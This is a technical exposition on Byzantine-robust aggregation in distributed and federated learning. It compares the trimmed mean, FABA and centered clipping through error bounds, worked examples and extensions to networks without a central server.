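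Xia and colleagues suggest starting with a small number of deletions for better performance and increasing it during training if there seem to be more corrupted workers. If corrupted workers outnumber deletions, the server has no guarantee until it increases the number. Starting with a high number is safer, but when workers have very different data, each extra deletion can remove useful information from the update, such as another digit in the nine-digit example.

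## The three rules side by side

Every bound on ρ limits the error as a multiple of the honest spread M, so one table can compare them. The figures are for ten workers and a model with many parameters. The last column gives the corrupted fraction at which each bound reaches 1, the value a server would get by copying one honest worker's message.

| Rule | Bound on ρ | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.4 | Reaches 1 at δ = |
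|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | min{δ/(1 − 2δ), 1} | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean, Peng and colleagues | 3δ√R/(1 − 2δ) | 1.13 | 2.83 | 5.95 | 14.70 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues | √(6δ(1 − δ))/(1 − 2δ) | 0.92 | 1.63 | 2.81 | 6.00 | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean, exact worst case | √(δ/(1 − 2δ)) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Centered clipping, Peng and colleagues | √(24δ) | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.68 | 3.10 | 0.04 |
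| Centered clipping, one step with τ = 2M | 3δ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| FABA, Peng and colleagues | 2δ/(1 − 3δ) | 0.29 | 1.00 | 6.00 | no bound | 0.20 |
| FABA, first honest deletion | 2δ/(1 − 2δ) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

In both rows for centered clipping, the server must start within M of the honest mean and must know M to set the radius. For the bound √(24δ), it also uses δ. The trimmed mean and FABA need only the messages and the number of corrupted workers P, but their figures hold only if the server has the correct value of P.

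Clipping cannot beat the lower bound even with the side information. In the earlier example with pairs at −1 and +1, a starting point of 0 is within M of both possible honest means, so it does not help the server tell the two cases apart.

### How the ranking depends on δ and on the proof

Judged by the constants that Peng and colleagues prove, FABA is the best of the three rules at δ = 0.1, followed by the trimmed mean and then centered clipping. At δ = 0.3 the order is reversed, although FABA and the trimmed mean are almost equal. Neither order follows from the thresholds. FABA's proof covers δ only up to 1/3, while the proofs for the other two go up to 1/2, yet FABA's bound is the smallest until δ is about 0.26.

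*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* also bounds all three rules in terms of M, but its bounds give yet another ranking. With one corrupted worker in ten, the bound is 0.53M for the trimmed mean, about 1.5M for FABA and about 28M for centered clipping. The clipping bound is so large because its proof adapts the theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues and doubles that theorem's constant from 4000 to 8000. (The summary table gives clipping's constant as of order δ^(1/4), but the inequality in the appendix gives order √δ.) Clipping's guarantee at the same corrupted fraction is therefore 28M or 0.3M, depending on the proof.

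The smallest bound for each rule is a better basis for comparison, because some attack reaches it or comes arbitrarily close. For FABA this is certain only up to δ = 1/3. All three of these bounds equal exactly 1/2 at δ = 1/6:

- Below 1/6, FABA has the smallest worst-case error and the trimmed mean the largest.
- Between 1/6 and 1/3, the trimmed mean is slightly better than one clipping step, and FABA is last.
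- Above 1/3, one clipping step is best, provided that it has its good starting point.

If the server repeats the clipping step and M is known, centered clipping reaches the lower bound for every δ up to 1/3. Its place in this order therefore also depends on how many steps the server takes.

### Five messages, three outputs

In an earlier example, three honest workers send −1, 0 and 0, and two corrupted workers both send 2.9. The honest mean is −1/3 and M is 2/3. FABA deletes two honest messages and returns 1.93, an error of 3.4M.

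The trimmed mean drops the two largest values (both 2.9) and the two smallest (−1 and one of the 0s). It returns the remaining 0, so its error is 1/3, or 0.5M.

For centered clipping, let the server start at 0 with τ = 2M = 4/3. It leaves the honest differences unchanged and shortens both 2.9s to 4/3, so one step gives

(−1 + 0 + 0 + 4/3 + 4/3)/5 = 1/3

The error is 2/3, which equals M. The starting point was 0.5M from the honest mean, so the step doubled the error. With more steps of the same radius, the output approaches 2/3 and the error grows toward 1.5M.

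It would be wrong to conclude that the trimmed mean is the best rule and FABA the worst. The value 2.9 is tailored to FABA, which would have deleted both false messages if they had been slightly larger than 3. Other false messages change the order:

| Both corrupted workers send | Trimmed mean's error | Error of one clipping step | FABA's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0.5M | 1.0M | 3.4M |
| 100 | 0.5M | 1.0M | 0 |
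| −100 | 1.0M | 0.6M | 0 |

The trimmed mean drops the false values whether they are 2.9 or 100, and clipping shortens them to 4/3 in both cases. When the false values are −100, the trimmed mean drops them and both 0s, and returns −1.

An attacker who knows the rule will look for its particular worst case:

- Against the trimmed mean, the corrupted workers send values so extreme that the server drops them all, along with honest values at the other end. With −100 this already causes the largest possible error in a single coordinate, M. With many parameters the error can reach 1.41M at δ = 0.4, if different honest workers hold the extreme values in different coordinates.
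- Against clipping, the attack works best when the starting point is a full M from the honest mean. The corrupted workers then send long messages that push the result further in the same direction. If the server in the example starts at 1/3 and they send 100, it returns 0.47, an error of 1.2M.
- Against FABA, the corrupted workers send moderate values opposite the honest outliers, just close enough that the server deletes the outliers first.

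A single example can still give a lower bound on a rule's worst error. FABA's worst error at δ = 0.4 is at least 3.4M, which is more than the other two rules can reach at that fraction under the table's assumptions. The example does not show whether the trimmed mean or clipping has the larger worst error, because neither error in the first row is that rule's worst.

### What the server has to know

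The trimmed mean and FABA need an estimate of P, while centered clipping needs a starting point and a radius.

Underestimating P can cause very large errors. In the earlier example with eight honest 0s and two false millions, FABA returns about 111,111 if it deletes only one message. If the server assumes one corrupted worker, the trimmed mean drops one of the millions and one 0, then averages the rest to get 125,000. M is zero in this example, so no multiple of it bounds either error.

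*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) states as a theorem that some rules, such as the trimmed mean, are robust up to the assumed number of corrupted workers but have no guarantee for any larger number. The coordinate-wise median and a clipping step with τ = 2M don't need a value for P, so the server can't set it wrong. If three workers in ten are corrupted when the server expected two, the clipping step's bound rises only from 0.6M to 0.9M.

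Clipping loses this advantage if the server sets the radius to the R-th smallest distance between a message and the starting point. When P is too low, R = W − P is too high, and that distance may belong to a corrupted message. The attackers can then make the radius as large as they want.

### The cost of assuming too many

An estimate that is too high keeps the error bounded but makes it larger. In *Phocas*, the number of values trimmed from each end is separate from the number of corrupted values, and can be any whole number below W/2. Call the trimmed number q, and suppose it is at least P. The most harmful false values are still the enormous ones, and the calculation for q = P carries over with q in its place. It gives a worst-case error of

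√(q/(R − q)) · M

The table compares this with the corresponding bound for FABA when one worker in ten is corrupted.

| Number of corrupted workers the server assumes | Trimmed mean | FABA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | unbounded | unbounded |
| 1 (correct) | 0.35M | 0.25M |
| 2 | 0.53M | 0.41M |
| 3 | 0.71M | 0.61M |
| 4 | 0.89M | 0.88M |

At q = 4 the trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values in each coordinate, which makes it the coordinate-wise median. This setting can cause an error of 0.82M even if no worker is corrupted.

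*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in two other rules, which use loss functions to limit the influence of distant messages. Overestimating the number of corrupted workers increases their error bound, while underestimating it may make training diverge. The paper suggests that in practice the server can assume the largest number that the rule can withstand.

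For the trimmed mean, this advice greatly increases the worst-case error when corruption is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 workers are corrupted. The worst-case error is 0.10M if the server trims 10 values from each end. It roughly doubles, to 0.23M, if the server trims 50, and rises about tenfold, to 1.01M, if it trims the maximum of 499. A generous upper estimate is therefore a better choice than the maximum, as long as there is some basis for it.

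### A wrong start or radius

Centered clipping can give poor updates even when P has no effect. Suppose one worker in ten is corrupted, and the server uses τ = 2M and starts 100M from the honest mean. The nine honest workers each pull by 2M toward the honest mean, and the corrupted one pulls by 2M in the opposite direction. Each step is the average of these pulls, 1.6M, so the server needs about 60 steps to get close. At the default of one step per round, that means about 60 rounds of poor updates even if the honest mean stays still.

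A clipping radius that is too small similarly biases the result toward the majority. If the radius is too large, corrupted workers can still shift the result by at most δτ in one step. A wrong radius therefore does limited damage, whereas corrupted workers can shift the trimmed mean and FABA by any amount if P is too low.

The radius that Peng and colleagues use depends on an estimate of δ as well as on M. Here too, underestimating δ does more harm than overestimating it. With one worker in ten corrupted, a correct estimate gives a worst-case error of 0.7M. An estimate of 1% increases the radius to about 20M and the worst-case error to 2.1M. An estimate of 50% reduces the radius to 2M and the worst-case error to 0.3M. The high estimate gives a smaller error than the correct one because the published radius is larger than necessary.

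### Computing cost

Plain averaging goes through all W·D numbers once, where W is the number of workers and D is the number of parameters. A clipping step goes through them about twice, first to measure each message's distance from the starting point and then to add up the shortened differences, so the work per step is proportional to W·D. Karimireddy and colleagues treat D as fixed, describe the work as proportional to W, and contrast this with Krum, whose work grows with W².

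Allouah and colleagues give the trimmed mean's running time as proportional to D·W·log W, the time needed to sort W values in each of D coordinates. A server can avoid the logarithm because it only has to find the P largest and P smallest values, not sort them all. Standard selection algorithms do this in time proportional to W per coordinate.

FABA makes P passes over the remaining messages, so its running time is proportional to P·W·D. With 100 workers, 10 of them corrupted, it computes 955 distances. One clipping step computes 100, and Krum computes all 4,950 distances between pairs of messages. Overestimating P makes FABA less accurate and also slower, because each deletion takes another pass.

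If a model is too large for one server, the trimmed mean is the easiest rule to split up. Each server can process its own block of parameters without exchanging anything with the others. With clipping, each server can compute only part of a message's squared distance, so the servers have to exchange and add up these parts, one number per worker for each step. FABA requires such an exchange in each of its P passes.

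Karimireddy and colleagues mention compatibility with secure aggregation as another practical advantage of clipping. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server learn the sum of the workers' messages but not the individual ones. The trimmed mean and FABA do not fit this method directly, because they compare individual messages. But clipping would require each worker to clip its own message, since the server sees only the sum. A corrupted worker could skip that step unless the protocol also checked the length of what it sent.

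## From one aggregation to a whole training run

A bound on ρ limits the error in a single update. But training takes thousands of updates, and small errors in the same direction could add up. A guarantee for training has to limit their combined effect on f, the average loss of the honest workers.

### From error to progress

Suppose that every honest worker sends its exact gradient. In this case the proof by Peng and colleagues needs three assumptions:

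- The loss f never falls below some value f*.
- The gradient of f changes by at most L times the distance that the parameters move.
- No honest worker's gradient is ever more than ξ away from the gradient of f.

Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of f at the current parameters x, and let a be the aggregator's output. If the step size γ is at most 1/L, one step gives

f(x_new) ≤ f(x) − (γ/2) · ‖∇f(x)‖² + (γ/2) · ‖a − ∇f(x)‖²

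The loss is sure to fall as long as the gradient is longer than the aggregator's error. Over T rounds it can fall by at most F₀, the difference between the initial loss and f*. Adding up the inequality over all rounds therefore gives

average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2F₀/(γT) + average of ‖a − ∇f‖²

The first term goes to zero as training continues. A ρ-robust aggregator's error is at most ρξ in every round, so in the long run the squared gradient averages at most ρ²ξ².

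The trimmed mean can reach this limit exactly. In the example with nine honest workers who each hold one digit, a corrupted tenth worker sends only zeros and the output is zero. The model never moves, and its squared gradient stays at 1/9. If the honest gradients are never further apart than they are here, ξ² is 8/9. Since ρ² is 1/8 for the trimmed mean at δ = 0.1, ρ²ξ² is also 1/9.

A bound on the average is not enough for the server to determine which round's parameters to keep, because it never sees the true gradient. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues keep the parameters from the round with the shortest aggregated update, which loosens their bound by a factor of 4.

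### Small biases hidden in noise

Let σ² bound the expected squared size of the noise that small batches add to one worker's gradient. This noise widens the spread of honest gradients, so corrupted workers can send messages that look like ordinary noisy gradients in any one round but always err in the same direction. These *time-coupled* attacks work because a bias accumulates over time, while noise largely cancels. Over 10,000 rounds, independent errors with a typical size of 1 add up to about 100, while a constant bias of 0.1 adds up to 1,000.

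Karimireddy and colleagues (2021) prove that a method cannot avoid this problem if its result would stay the same when workers swapped messages within any round. When workers send plain gradients, this applies to the trimmed mean, FABA and centered clipping. Centered clipping is included because the server carries over only the combined result from the previous round, not a record of who sent what. For any such method, there is a training task on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ, however long training runs. This excess is largest when the loss is nearly flat, because μ is the smallest curvature of the loss.

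A simplified version of the argument uses 100 workers and two situations:

1. All the workers are honest. In each round, each worker's gradient is 10 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is 0.5.
2. Ninety honest workers always send 0, which is the true gradient. Of the ten corrupted workers, about five send 10 in each round, and the exact number varies as it would in the first situation.

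A server that ignores the senders' identities sees the same mixture of 0s and 10s in both situations. Whatever update it chooses, it is off by at least 0.25 in one of them, and further rounds give it no new information. (In about one round in a hundred, the first situation would produce more than ten 10s, which ten corrupted workers cannot imitate. The theorem requires a number of workers that grows slowly with the number of rounds.)

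### How worker momentum exposes the bias

A server can tell these situations apart if it can track each worker over time. In the first, the 10s come from different workers each time, and every worker's long-run average is close to 0.5. In the second, the honest workers average 0 and the corrupted ones average about 5.

With worker momentum, this difference appears in the messages themselves. With β = 0.99, each worker sends an average over roughly its last 100 gradients. In the first situation, the messages typically lie within about 0.15 of 0.5, and the trimmed mean returns a value near 0.5. In the second, the trimmed mean discards whatever the corrupted workers send unless it is close to 0. The server doesn't have to store histories, because each worker keeps its own.

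Averaging over old gradients introduces error, because the workers computed them at earlier parameters. Peng and colleagues limit this error by setting 1 − β = 8Lγ. Momentum averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. If the updates stay about the same length, the parameters move by about γ/(1 − β) = 1/(8L) times that length over those rounds. The gradient therefore changes by at most about an eighth of the length of an update.

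For long training runs, the step size in their theorem is proportional to 1/√T. A run that is 100 times as long uses steps a tenth as large, and its momentum averages over ten times as many gradients, so the noise left in that average goes to zero as T grows. They note that a squared gradient of order ρ²(σ² + ξ²) remains without momentum, but only ρ²ξ² remains with it.

When all workers draw their data from the same distribution, ξ is zero and nothing remains. For this case Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls roughly as

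σ · √((1/W + cδ)/T)

where c is the constant from their definition of robustness. Without corruption, doubling the number of workers halves the number of rounds needed. Corruption adds the term cδ, which more workers do not reduce. With 100 workers, ten of them corrupted, and c = 1, the bound requires 11 times as many rounds as without corruption. With the constant of 4000 that they prove for centered clipping, it requires about 40,000 times as many.

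### The complete theorem in numbers

With noise and momentum, Peng and colleagues prove that the average expected squared gradient is at most

15ρ²ξ² + terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/√T

The factor of 15 was 1 in the exact-gradient argument. Splitting the spread of the messages into noise and heterogeneity contributes a factor of 3. The remaining factor of 5 comes from the lag, which the proof treats as a separate error and offsets with half of the guaranteed fall in the loss.

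At δ = 0.1, the bounds on the squared gradient are as follows, in multiples of ξ²:

| Rule and source of ρ | ρ | Exact gradients, ρ² | Noise and momentum, 15ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABA, Peng and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.08 | 1.22 |
| FABA, first honest deletion | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Trimmed mean, Peng and colleagues, 9 honest workers | 1.13 | 1.27 | 19.0 |
| Trimmed mean, Peng and colleagues, 900 honest workers | 11.25 | 127 | 1,898 |
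| Trimmed mean, exact worst case | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.88 |

In the nine-digit example, the squared gradient is 0.125ξ² before training starts. Every number in the last column is larger, so an untrained model would satisfy all of these guarantees. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a useful model at this level of heterogeneity, but it does show that attackers cannot make the average gradient arbitrarily large and how the bound depends on ρ and ξ.

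The vanishing terms are also larger than the short version of the theorem suggests, because it omits a factor of about R in front of ρ²σ². The factor appears because ρ is defined using the farthest honest message, and the proof bounds the largest noise among R workers by the sum of their noise. This bound is loose when noise is spread over many parameters, since all the workers' noise vectors then have about the same length.

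*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) extends the analysis of momentum to losses whose curvature can grow with the size of the gradient, so no single constant L has to bound the curvature everywhere.

### Different data leave an error that no method removes

Neither momentum nor a longer run helps against heterogeneity. The earlier example of eight 0s and two 1s extends to training if eight workers have the loss x²/2 and two have the loss (x − 1)²/2. The best parameter is 0 if the two are corrupted, and 0.25 if they are honest and two of the other eight are corrupted. Every worker's messages are consistent with its own loss in both cases, so we can't use past messages to tell the cases apart. For any final x, the gradient of the honest workers' average loss has magnitude at least 0.125 in one of the two cases.

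In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for every training method, including randomized ones. Let G² bound the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean. The squared gradient that remains is then at least of order δG², however many gradients the workers compute. In the example, the average squared distance is 0.1875 when the two workers are honest, and the remaining squared gradient is about a twelfth of that distance, at 0.0156.

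With exact gradients, the trimmed mean's error is within a factor of four of the best possible. Its constant κ is δ/(1 − 2δ) by the average measure, so the descent argument gives an error of at most δ/(1 − 2δ) · G². The example generalizes to show that no method can guarantee an error below a quarter of that bound.

For other rules κ can be larger, and researchers have recently studied whether the training error must then be larger too. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems with different solutions and a robust aggregator that returns the same output for both, so no method that relies on this aggregator can solve both. The result is for the worst aggregator that meets a given definition, so a particular rule may do better.

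### When disagreement grows with the gradient

The assumption that the honest spread has a fixed upper limit fails even for simple problems. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest workers and one parameter x. One worker's loss is x²/2, so its gradient is x, while the other's loss is constant, so its gradient is 0. Both gradients are |x|/2 away from the honest mean of x/2, so the spread grows without limit as |x| does.

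(For a common type of classifier, softmax regression, Peng and colleagues prove that ξ is finite, because its gradients cannot be longer than a limit set by the data.)

Allouah and colleagues replace the fixed limit with *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity*. For all parameters x, the honest workers' gradients must satisfy

(1/R) · Σ ‖∇f_w(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

where f_w is the loss of honest worker w. G² covers the disagreement that remains where the average gradient is zero, and B measures how fast disagreement grows with the length of that gradient. The two-worker example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

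They prove that if G is positive, no training method can guarantee a bounded error unless

δ < 1/(2 + B²)

The limit is the familiar 1/2 when B = 0, and falls to 1/3 when B² = 1, 1/4 when B² = 2 and 1/10 when B² = 8.

The reason is that some honest workers may be almost indifferent. Suppose nine workers have the following losses, where K is a large number:

- three have the loss (x − z)²/2, with a minimum at z;
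- three have the nearly flat loss x²/(2K), with a minimum at 0;
- three have the loss x²/2, also with a minimum at 0.

Either the first three workers or the last three are corrupted. The flat losses have almost no influence on x, which leaves three honest workers and three corrupted ones, and the server cannot tell which group is honest. The best x is close to z if the first group is honest and 0 if the last group is.

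For B = 1, the dissimilarity condition holds in both situations as long as z² ≤ 4KG². With G = 1 and K = 100, z can be 20, and for every x, the loss in one of the two situations is at least 24.7 above its minimum. With K = 10,000, z can be 200 and the excess is about 2,500. The attackers' effect grows without limit as K increases, even though only a third of the workers are corrupted and G and B stay the same.

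The same reasoning gives the general formula. If a share p of the honest workers send the same gradient and the rest send 0, the average squared distance from the mean is (1 − p)/p times the squared length of the mean. This ratio can be at most B², so p can be as small as 1/(1 + B²). Corrupted workers can match the number of honest workers sending the gradient once δ = p(1 − δ), which gives δ = 1/(2 + B²). In the nine-digit example, only one honest worker in nine contributes to each digit, so the ratio is 8 and the limit is 1/10. One corrupted worker in ten was therefore just enough to stop the model from moving.

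B can be large in practice. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L_max/μ is 5, B² is 9 and the limit is 1/11. However, this formula gives only an upper estimate of B. If all the losses are the same parabola, it gives B² = 1, although the true value is 0.

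They also trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest workers, each holding data for one digit, and one to nine corrupted workers that reversed the sign of their gradients. All the robust methods they tried, including one based on the trimmed mean, failed once more than a quarter of the workers were corrupted. The experiment used only one attack, so smaller fractions may not be safe against others.

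### What happens to the three thresholds

The limit of 1/(2 + B²) applies to all training methods, whichever aggregator they use. A threshold of 1/2 for a single aggregation is therefore too high for training whenever B is positive. The threshold of 1/3 from the published proof for FABA is too high if B² is above 1, and even the threshold of 0.1 for centered clipping is too high if B² is above 8.

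The descent argument shows what a rule can still guarantee. The squared error is now at most κ(G² + B²‖∇f‖²), and the part with B² cancels some of the progress. Allouah and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and κB² below 1, the average squared gradient is at most

κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2LF₀/((1 − κB²) · T)

They knew of no aggregator with the smallest possible κ, so their proof did not reach the limit of 1/(2 + B²) for any actual rule. The trimmed mean reaches this limit because its exact constant is κ = δ/(1 − 2δ), so κB² is below 1 exactly when δ is below 1/(2 + B²). With their larger constant for the trimmed mean, the threshold for B = 1 would have been 0.11 instead of 0.33.

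Suppose δ = 0.1 and B² = 4, so κ = 0.125 and κB² = 0.5. The remaining squared gradient is at most 0.25G², twice the bound for B = 0, and training may need twice as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether this slowdown can be avoided. Ruan and colleagues prove that, when only κ is known about the aggregator, no guarantee on the error can have a lower order than κG²/(1 − κB²), with or without momentum. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses the same limit on the corrupted fraction and bounds B² by how much the curvatures of the workers' losses differ.

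FABA's error bounds are stated in terms of M, so they fit a stricter version of the condition better. Suppose M² ≤ ξ² + b²‖∇f‖² for all parameters. Then the descent argument works if ρb < 1. The table gives the corrupted fraction at which each bound on ρ reaches 1/b.

| Rule and bound | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trimmed mean, exact worst case | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
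| Centered clipping, Peng and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Centered clipping, one step with τ = 2M | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| FABA, Peng and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| FABA, first honest deletion | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The figures for clipping again require side information, now in every round. At b = 3, FABA's threshold of 1/8 exceeds the limit of 1/(2 + B²) = 1/(2 + 9) = 1/11. The two are consistent because FABA's threshold relies on the stricter condition, which rules out a few honest workers lying very far from the rest, while the limit allows for such workers.

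### Models that can fit everyone's data

If G is zero, training can reach an exact solution despite corrupted workers. G is zero when the model has enough parameters to fit all the honest workers' data at once. Every honest gradient is then zero at the best parameters, so the honest gradients get closer together as training approaches that point, and false messages can shift the aggregate less.

In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence in this case with noisy gradients and momentum when B² is below 1/(60cδ). For the trimmed mean at δ = 0.1, this allows B² up to about 0.27, compared with 8 in the theorem for exact gradients.

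The aggregator's error has to shrink as the honest messages converge. With centered clipping, this happens only if the server reduces the radius τ during training. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows that with a fixed radius, an error of δτ/2 can remain after any number of steps, even if all honest workers send the same message.

### Bucketing

Bucketing and nearest-neighbor mixing are both meant to make the honest messages more alike before the server aggregates them. In bucketing, the server randomly divides the messages into groups of size s, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the W/s averages.

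Averaging within groups of s honest workers reduces the squared spread by a factor of about s. But one corrupted worker can spoil its group's average, so the corrupted fraction among the averages can be up to s times as high as among the workers. If ten of 100 workers are corrupted, groups of two give 50 averages, of which up to ten may be corrupted. Groups of five give 20 averages, and up to half may be corrupted, which no rule can withstand.

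Karimireddy and colleagues designed bucketing for rules such as Krum and the coordinate-wise median, whose error does not shrink as the fraction of corrupted workers, δ, falls. Bucketing with large groups reduces that error to the best possible order. Their theorem does not cover the trimmed mean, whose error already shrinks with δ.

For the trimmed mean, the two effects of bucketing roughly cancel. Its constant κ rises from δ/(1 − 2δ) to sδ/(1 − 2sδ), while the squared spread falls to about V/s. The product is

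δ/(1 − 2sδ) · V

This bound is larger than the one without bucketing, and it leaves out a further error that arises because some honest workers share a group with a corrupted one. At δ = 0.1, the factor in front of V rises from 0.125 to 0.17 for pairs and to 0.5 for groups of four. The threshold on the fraction of corrupted workers falls from 1/2 to 1/(2s) for groups of s. The guarantee also holds only on average over random groupings, so the error for an unlucky grouping can exceed the bound.

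### Nearest-neighbor mixing

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues replace each message with the average of the R messages closest to it, including itself, instead of using random groups. The server then applies the robust rule to all W averages. The number of messages stays the same, so the corrupted fraction does not rise. The server has to compare all pairs of messages, which takes time proportional to D·W².

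They prove that mixing changes a rule's constant from κ to at most

8δ/(1 − δ) · (κ + 1)

For the median, mixing restores an error that shrinks with δ. For the trimmed mean, substituting κ = δ/(1 − 2δ) into the bound for mixing gives exactly 8κ, so the proven guarantee becomes eight times weaker. With B = 1, it would cover training only up to δ = 0.1 instead of 1/3. The factor of 8 may well be an artifact of the proof, but no better proof could show that mixing improves the worst case, because the trimmed mean already has the smallest κ of any rule, including mixing followed by trimming.

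Mixing can still help against particular attacks. In the nine-digit example, the corrupted worker sends only zeros, and every honest message is closer to the zeros than to the other honest messages. Each mixed message is therefore an average of the zeros and eight of the nine digits. The trimmed mean of these mixed messages has an error of at most 0.11, compared with 0.33 without mixing, and the model moves again. Which digits lose weight depends on how the server breaks ties.

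Allouah and colleagues also compared the methods on handwritten digits, with very uneven data and four of 17 workers corrupted. Under the most harmful of five attacks, accuracy was 27% for the trimmed mean alone, 43% with bucketing and 79% with mixing. Bucketing helped against three of the attacks but reduced accuracy under the other two. With buckets of two, the server had only nine averages, and trimming four from each end left just the median. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean so much.

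## Networks without a central server

In decentralized training, no machine collects all the messages. Each worker keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with a few other workers, its neighbors. A round has three steps:

1. The worker takes a gradient step on its own data.
2. It sends the resulting model to its neighbors and receives theirs.
3. It combines these models with its own, using an aggregator, and starts the next round from the result.

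Workers now send each other whole models instead of gradients. A corrupted worker can send a different false model to each neighbor, but every honest worker can at least trust its own model.

A server gives all workers the same parameters at the start of each round. Without one, the honest workers' models can drift apart, so the aggregator has to bring them back together as well as limit the influence of false messages.

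### Disagreement without any corrupted worker

Wu and colleagues show with six honest workers that a robust rule can fail at this second task. Three workers hold the value 0 and three hold 10, and each value is the best one for its worker's data, so all gradients are zero. Every worker is linked to the two others in its own group and to two in the other group. A worker in the first group therefore compares 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The median is 0, so the worker keeps its value. Every other worker also keeps its value, so the two groups never agree.

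The trimmed mean does better if it drops one value from each end. The first group then moves to 3.33 and the second to 6.67, so the gap shrinks to a third of its size each round. FABA with one deletion halves the gap. But if the workers assume two corrupted neighbors, the trimmed mean becomes the median and FABA deletes both values from the other group, so neither rule closes the gap. Overestimating the number of corrupted workers can therefore prevent agreement here, whereas with a server it only made the error larger.

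### How small the contraction constant must be

To measure this, Wu and colleagues define the contraction constant for one worker's neighborhood, which consists of the worker and its neighbors. Let x̄ₙ be a weighted average of the honest models in worker n's neighborhood, and Mₙ the largest distance from one of those models to x̄ₙ. The aggregators have contraction constant ρ if, for every honest worker n,

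‖output of worker n − x̄ₙ‖ ≤ ρ · Mₙ

With a server, any finite ρ limits the damage. Without one, Wu and colleagues can prove that the honest workers come to agree only if

ρ < λ/(8√R)

where R is again the number of honest workers. The number λ depends on the links between honest workers and on the weights in x̄ₙ. If every worker could replace its model with exactly x̄ₙ, one round would leave at most a share 1 − λ of the squared disagreement. When all honest workers are linked and have equal weights, λ is 1. In a long chain, where information needs many rounds to get from one end to the other, λ is close to 0.

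The condition is very strict. With 100 honest workers and all possible links, ρ must be below 0.0125. Even with a single corrupted worker, FABA's smallest proven constant, 2δ/(1 − 2δ), is 0.02, which is above that limit.

The factor √R comes from the proof. Suppose all honest workers are linked and their models lie within M of their mean. Each output is then within ρM of that mean, and so is the average of the outputs, so every output is within 2ρM of that average. The spread therefore shrinks whenever ρ is below 1/2, for any number of workers. For FABA and the trimmed mean, it shrinks if fewer than one worker in six is corrupted.

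In their 2026 paper on decentralized training, Peng and colleagues also remove the √R. Their condition is ρ < (1 − η)/4, where η, which they write as λ, is large when the network is poorly connected and 0 when all honest workers are linked with equal weights. When η is 0, FABA meets the condition for δ below 1/10. But the condition requires η to be below 1, and if all honest workers have equal influence, that is possible only when each one's neighborhood contains more than half of them. Sparse networks therefore fail the condition even without corruption, although ordinary averaging leads to agreement in any connected network.

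### Equal influence

Workers can agree on the wrong model if some of them influence it more than others. Suppose three honest workers A, B and C form a chain with B in the middle, and each averages its own model and its neighbors' models equally. B's model enters all three averages, while A's and C's each enter only two. In the long run B has an influence of 3/7, and A and C have 2/7 each. If the best values for their data are 0, 7 and 0, training ends at 3 instead of the true average of 2.33.

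Wu and colleagues therefore add a second design criterion, which concerns the weights in the averages x̄ₙ. They arrange these weights in a table called the *virtual mixing matrix*, with one row for each honest worker as a receiver of models and one column for each as a sender. It is virtual because no worker can compute it without knowing who is honest. Each row sums to 1 by definition. If each column does too, the matrix is *doubly stochastic*, and every honest worker has the same influence.

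One way to achieve this is to have any two neighbors give each other's models the same weight. A common choice is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of neighbors of whichever worker has more. Each worker gives the remaining weight to its own model. In the chain, A then gives B's model a weight of 1/3 and its own 2/3, and the result is 2.33.

Giving workers unequal influence lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in a test by Wu and colleagues with ten honest workers, each holding one digit, and two corrupted ones. Without an attack, FABA reached 89.3% accuracy on a network where it gives workers unequal influence, while a version with equal influence reached 90.2%.

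### Two rules designed for networks

That version is *iterative outlier scissor* (IOS), which Wu and colleagues derived from FABA. Each worker computes a weighted average of the models in its neighborhood and deletes the neighbor's model farthest from that average. It does this once for each neighbor it assumes to be corrupted, and never deletes its own model.

*Self-centered clipping* adapts centered clipping by using each worker's own model as the starting point. The worker shortens its neighbors' differences from that model to at most τ, then adds their weighted sum to the model. An honest worker's model is always within Mₙ of x̄ₙ, so it is a good starting point, which a server has to obtain in some other way.

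Both rules can achieve equal influence even when some neighbors are corrupted. The target x̄ₙ adds each corrupted neighbor's weight to the weight of the worker's own model.

*On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) gives constants for both rules and for the trimmed mean. It studies workers who add noise to their models to protect their data, and finds that this noise is more harmful when ρ is larger or influence is less equal.

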